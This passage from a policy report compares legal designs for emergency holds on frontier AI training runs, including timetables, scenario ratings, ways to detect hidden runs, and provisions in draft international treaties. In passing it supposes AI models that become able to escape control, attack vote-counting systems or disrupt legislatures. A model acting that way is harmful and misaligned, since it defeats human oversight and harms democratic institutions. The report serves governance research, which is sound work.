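| An amount of computing | Government use of a model, and reviews of continuing research | Better software, or a meter that stops during a freeze |

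The methods can be combined if a power ends as soon as any one of its conditions is met. A hold might end after ten days or when the institute clears the model, whichever comes first. A minister's access might end after seven days, when the repairs are finished, or when she has used up her chip-hours. If a power instead continued until every condition was met, an official who wanted to keep it could do so by delaying just one of them.

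An automatic measure needs one more safeguard, because its own rule may keep renewing it. If a freeze restarts whenever a faulty test gives a high score, a ten-day limit does little to end it. The clause should name a person who can suspend the rule itself, as China's regulators suspended their circuit breaker after four days. It should also name a substitute and require that the laboratory can reach both people at night. If the measure uses expiring chip licences, they would need working keys as well as legal authority.

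## Testing the designs on four scenarios

The earlier choices about who decides, on what evidence and for how long affect one another when combined in one clause. A drafter can see how by testing complete clauses against the same invented emergencies. The three clauses compared here allow only a hold on one training run, not control of a laboratory.

Under the first clause (self-declaration with later review), the official freezes the run immediately and files her reasons within a day. The freeze lapses unless a judge confirms it within seven days.

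The second design is an automatic response. The run freezes for ten days when the laboratory's test score exceeds a set figure, and freezes again if the score is still too high when the ten days are over. Nobody can start a freeze any other way, but one named person can lift it if the test was faulty.

The third clause combines the two.

### A combined timetable

The timetable below is this report's own illustration. No government has adopted it, and a drafter might reasonably change any of the numbers.

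| Time from the start | What happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An agreed trigger fires and the affected training run stops for 72 hours | The official can start the clock herself with a declaration |
| Hour 72 | The official signs a provisional declaration, which can extend the hold to day 7 at most | The hold lapses |
| Day 5 | The institute sends a rough finding to the official, the laboratory and every legislator | The vote goes ahead without it |
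| Day 7 | The legislature approves 30 more days by a simple majority | The hold lapses |
| Day 37 | It approves 30 more days with 60% of the votes | The hold lapses |
| Day 67 | It approves 30 more days with 70% | The hold lapses |
| Day 97, then every 30 days | It approves 30 more days with 80% | The hold lapses |
| Within 90 days of the end | A standing panel of judges and technical advisers publishes a full review | A court can order it to report |

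All deadlines run from the same moment, so the official can't add seven days to the automatic 72 hours. If the institute rules out the danger on day 5, the hold ends that day. The panel starts work at hour 0, and the laboratory can ask it to end an unlawful hold at any point.

The clause should forbid the laboratory from using any copy of the model for AI research during the hold, as well as from training it. In the invented case, the laboratory plans to hand its research to the model on Monday, and it could do that with a saved copy even while the training run was paused.

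Chatham House recommends national powers with a similar structure, activated automatically by triggers defined in advance. The powers would include temporary restrictions on a company's operations. Judicial limits and strict transparency would guard against misuse.

The institute needs six weeks for its full evaluation, so it would report on day 42 at the earliest, five days after the vote that requires 60%. Legislators would have to reach that larger majority without the full results. If they failed, the gradual ending described earlier would at least prohibit the riskiest uses of the model for another 20 days.

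Some things should be beyond the reach of any emergency declaration:

- elections, which take place on their normal dates
- the courts, which stay open to the laboratory, its customers and its staff
- the evaluators, whom nobody may dismiss, defund or shut out while the emergency lasts
- the clause itself, which nobody may amend or suspend during an emergency

The ban on moving elections is the hardest to defend without exceptions. If a model were attacking the systems that count votes, holding the election on time might be worse than a short delay. But a court could order that delay under ordinary election law, at the request of the election authority. The official who declared the emergency should have no say in the decision, since she or her minister may be about to lose the election.

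### How the three clauses compare

The ratings below are rough judgments. Mengesha and colleagues also used coarse scales in their tests of government responses, arguing that when there are few raters, a reliable order is more useful than precise but noisy scores.

| Scenario | Self-declaration with later review | Automatic response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real jump over three weeks | Fair: the official must hear of it and act | Fair: the test must cover the danger | Good: either route can start the hold |
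| A real climb over a year | Poor: no single day looks urgent | Fair: it starts, but may never end | Fair: it starts, and gains about three months |
| A false alarm | Good: she can ignore it | Poor: at least ten days, unless someone lifts it | Good: three to five days |
| A declaration in bad faith | Fair: seven days of pressure | Good: she can't start a freeze | Fair: seven days, or longer with a loyal legislature |

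The jump over three weeks is the invented case. Self-declaration works there because the laboratory called the official, who would otherwise have had nothing to act on. If she had spent three days taking legal advice, the model would have become able to manage tasks about 1.5 times as long, because in that laboratory the task length doubles about every five days. An automatic freeze avoids this delay, but only if the drafters chose a test that detects this danger. The combination fails to start only if both the test and the official miss the danger.

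The climb over a year is slower and in some ways harder. In the earlier example, task length doubles every four months and the model becomes able to escape after eight. It improves by about 4% a week, far too little for a test to detect reliably, so the official can always find a reason to wait another week. An automatic trigger removes the temptation to wait, but the test may still be inaccurate. If it misjudges task length by a factor of two, the freeze comes four months early or late.

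The bigger problem is that the model stays above the limit afterwards. The purely automatic clause would freeze the run again every ten days, indefinitely, although nobody had decided on a permanent ban. Under the combination, a government that can't get 80% of the votes must end the hold by day 97. Until then, it can try to pass an ordinary law on such models, which needs only a simple majority. It should have started work on that law much earlier, since it had eight months of warning before the trigger fired.

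In the false-alarm scenario, suppose a fault in the scoring software raises a harmless model's score above the limit, and the official believes the false score half the time. With self-declaration, she freezes the run for seven days in half of the cases, an average delay of 3.5 days. With the combination, half of the holds end after three days and the other half end on day 5, when the institute finds the fault, for an average of four days. The combination's average is half a day longer because its hold starts even when nobody has told the official anything. The automatic clause delays the run by at least ten days if the person who can lift the freeze is reluctant to do so.

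In the last scenario, a minister orders the official to freeze a laboratory shortly before an election because the laboratory has refused to give the government early use of its model. No test has shown any danger. The automatic clause protects best here, since the minister can't start a freeze without tampering with the test. The combination is weaker because it allows declarations without a trigger, for dangers that no test anticipates. The minister could freeze the laboratory for up to seven days, or 37 with a loyal majority. Extending the freeze further would take 60% of the votes, and the panel could stop him before then.

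A drafter who fears dishonest officials more than unforeseen dangers could remove the option to declare without a trigger. A compromise would be to keep the option but require a second signature from someone the minister can't dismiss, such as the head of the review panel's technical staff. The clause should also bar a second declaration about the same model unless there is new evidence. Otherwise, a minister could restart the seven days whenever they ran out.

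### Where the combination fails

The combination depends on several bodies doing their jobs within days. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated, and none of those required had a substitute. One missing capability could therefore make the whole response fail. That result is tentative, but the timetable is also vulnerable to a single failure.

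The legislature may be unable to meet, perhaps because it has dissolved before an election or an attack has cut off its members' communications. The hold then lapses on day 7, which could benefit a laboratory that wants to restart or a model capable of disrupting a remote vote. Letting the hold continue by default would be worse, because the official would then gain from keeping members away, as South Korea's president tried to do with soldiers. The clause could keep outgoing members in office for emergency votes and name a small committee, chosen in advance in proportion to the parties' seats, to act if the full legislature can't meet. If the committee can't meet either, the review panel could allow one seven-day extension.

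A developer may hide the run, so that no trigger fires and the official has nothing to declare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how to find a hidden run. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development. The researchers would start by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips that owners declare. Sites with more than 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which draws 700 watts, usually show up on satellite images because they need large electrical substations and give off a lot of heat.

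These methods are good at finding a secret data centre, but a laboratory could more easily hide the run in a known one. Inspectors can make this harder by limiting the cables between chips, since training currently requires much faster connections than answering users does. But a laboratory could still secretly use a finished model for research, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult this would be to monitor.

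Employees are probably the best source of information about a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so a large project would be hard to hide from everyone who might object. Their draft cancels any contract term that stops people from reporting violations, and offers asylum to people who report them. A national clause could also cancel such contract terms.

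The official who declares the emergency may also control the evidence. At the start, the laboratory usually knows more than she does, and Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Once she has frozen the run, though, she can choose which transcripts the institute sees, or classify the awkward ones. The institute may even be part of her department, as CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

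An automatic hold helps with this because it can send a sealed copy of the records to the review panel at hour 0, before anyone has a position to defend. When the official starts the clock herself, she may already have spent weeks choosing her evidence. Secret intelligence is harder still, because if she says a foreign spy service has stolen the model, the panel can read the file but most legislators would have to vote without seeing it.

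Finally, a rival state might not stop. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A seven-day hold on the leading American laboratory would use up about 3% of that lead. The share would rise to 17% by day 37 and nearly half by day 97. Each renewal would therefore be harder to justify, even if the danger were real and unchanged.

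Countries might also keep AI progress slow by threatening to interfere with their rivals' projects, a scenario that *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls "Threat of Sabotage." It requires little cooperation, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the stability as ambiguous, since the threats work only while each side can see and reach the other's projects. An agreement between the rivals would be much safer, if they could negotiate one.

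### What draft international agreements say

Researchers have been drafting such agreements for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Having a text ready can save a lot of time. Chatham House gives the example of a US-led amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The amendment was fully drafted years before governments were ready to agree to it in 2016.

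The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most developed emergency provisions. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for those above 10^22. A technical body would enforce these limits under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Every Council decision would need both members' consent, and either member could veto the technical body's actions.

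| Step | Combined timetable | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Longest urgent measure without a vote | 7 days | 30 days for a changed limit, and no end date for an order to pause a run |
| First answer to an alarm | The institute reports by day 5 | The accused state acknowledges within 36 hours and explains within 5 days |
| Access for outsiders | At once, if evaluators are already inside | 24 hours after the Council approves an inspection |
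| Approval to continue | A majority that rises with each renewal | Both the United States and China |
| Length of an approved measure | 30 days at a time | No fixed end |

The head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A single refusal ends the measure, which is the reverse of the Iran snapback. It isn't entirely clear whether a member would have to wait 30 days before vetoing the change. Under one provision, urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days", but the members' general veto has no such delay. A final text should settle this, since a veto on the first day would make the emergency power nearly worthless.

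MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the 30-day limit and the unanimous Council. *Article III*, another version of the provision from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a Council of 15 states instead. They have 24 hours to seek consensus on an urgent change and then decide by majority. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six could keep a measure in force against the wishes of both the United States and China. That avoids the veto, but the two states with the most advanced AI might ignore the result.

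In a fast takeoff, thirty days would be too long to leave a mistake uncorrected. But diplomats need more time than a national legislature does, and a shorter limit would make it easier for one state to end a necessary measure by stalling.

A separate power, the closest equivalent to the official's hold, lets the technical body pause an approved training run when monitoring shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The pause lasts until the body considers the run safe, with no fixed end date, no deadline for a finding and no duty to seek renewal. A veto could end it, but a pause caused by a false alarm could last for years if neither state cared about it. Applying the 30-day lapse to this power too would be a simple improvement.

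Inspections could be almost as quick as the combined timetable. If one state raises a concern and the other explains itself on day 5, the Council could approve an inspection that day and inspectors could be at the site on day 6. But approval needs both members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each state use its own intelligence services and by having inspectors approve the larger permitted runs in person.

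Its most dangerous provision allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A state may act without prior approval if it has "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. It must publish its reasons, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. This is the riskiest form of self-declaration with later review, because an airstrike can't be reversed and the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues regard force as a last resort, and set deadlines of hours and days hoping that states would wait for a ruling. They also argue that states would defend themselves whatever a treaty said. But a reviewing body that excludes the attacker would be a better check.

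The draft would also work poorly in a fast takeoff that had already begun. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before any model can automate AI research. They write that if such a model existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive.

A treaty among allies could instead give every member's leader access to kill switches. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) proposes this for nine founding countries that would build advanced AI together in data centres fitted with the switches. The main purpose is to stop the United States, which would hold 52% of the votes, from taking over the project. Using a kill switch would be much faster than holding a vote, but it would also let an ally shut down the project in bad faith.

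The drafts differ most on how the whole agreement should end. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and a state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender its large clusters of AI chips or make them unusable. Members of Forethought's treaty must replace it within five years of building AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, or by 2045 if that comes first. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

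Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken roughly that long, so members would have time to react if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Although four months is short notice for a treaty, it would be far too slow for an emergency that develops in three weeks. A state that felt threatened might not wait. Russia suspended its part in the New START nuclear treaty before the treaty expired, accusing the United States of breaking it.
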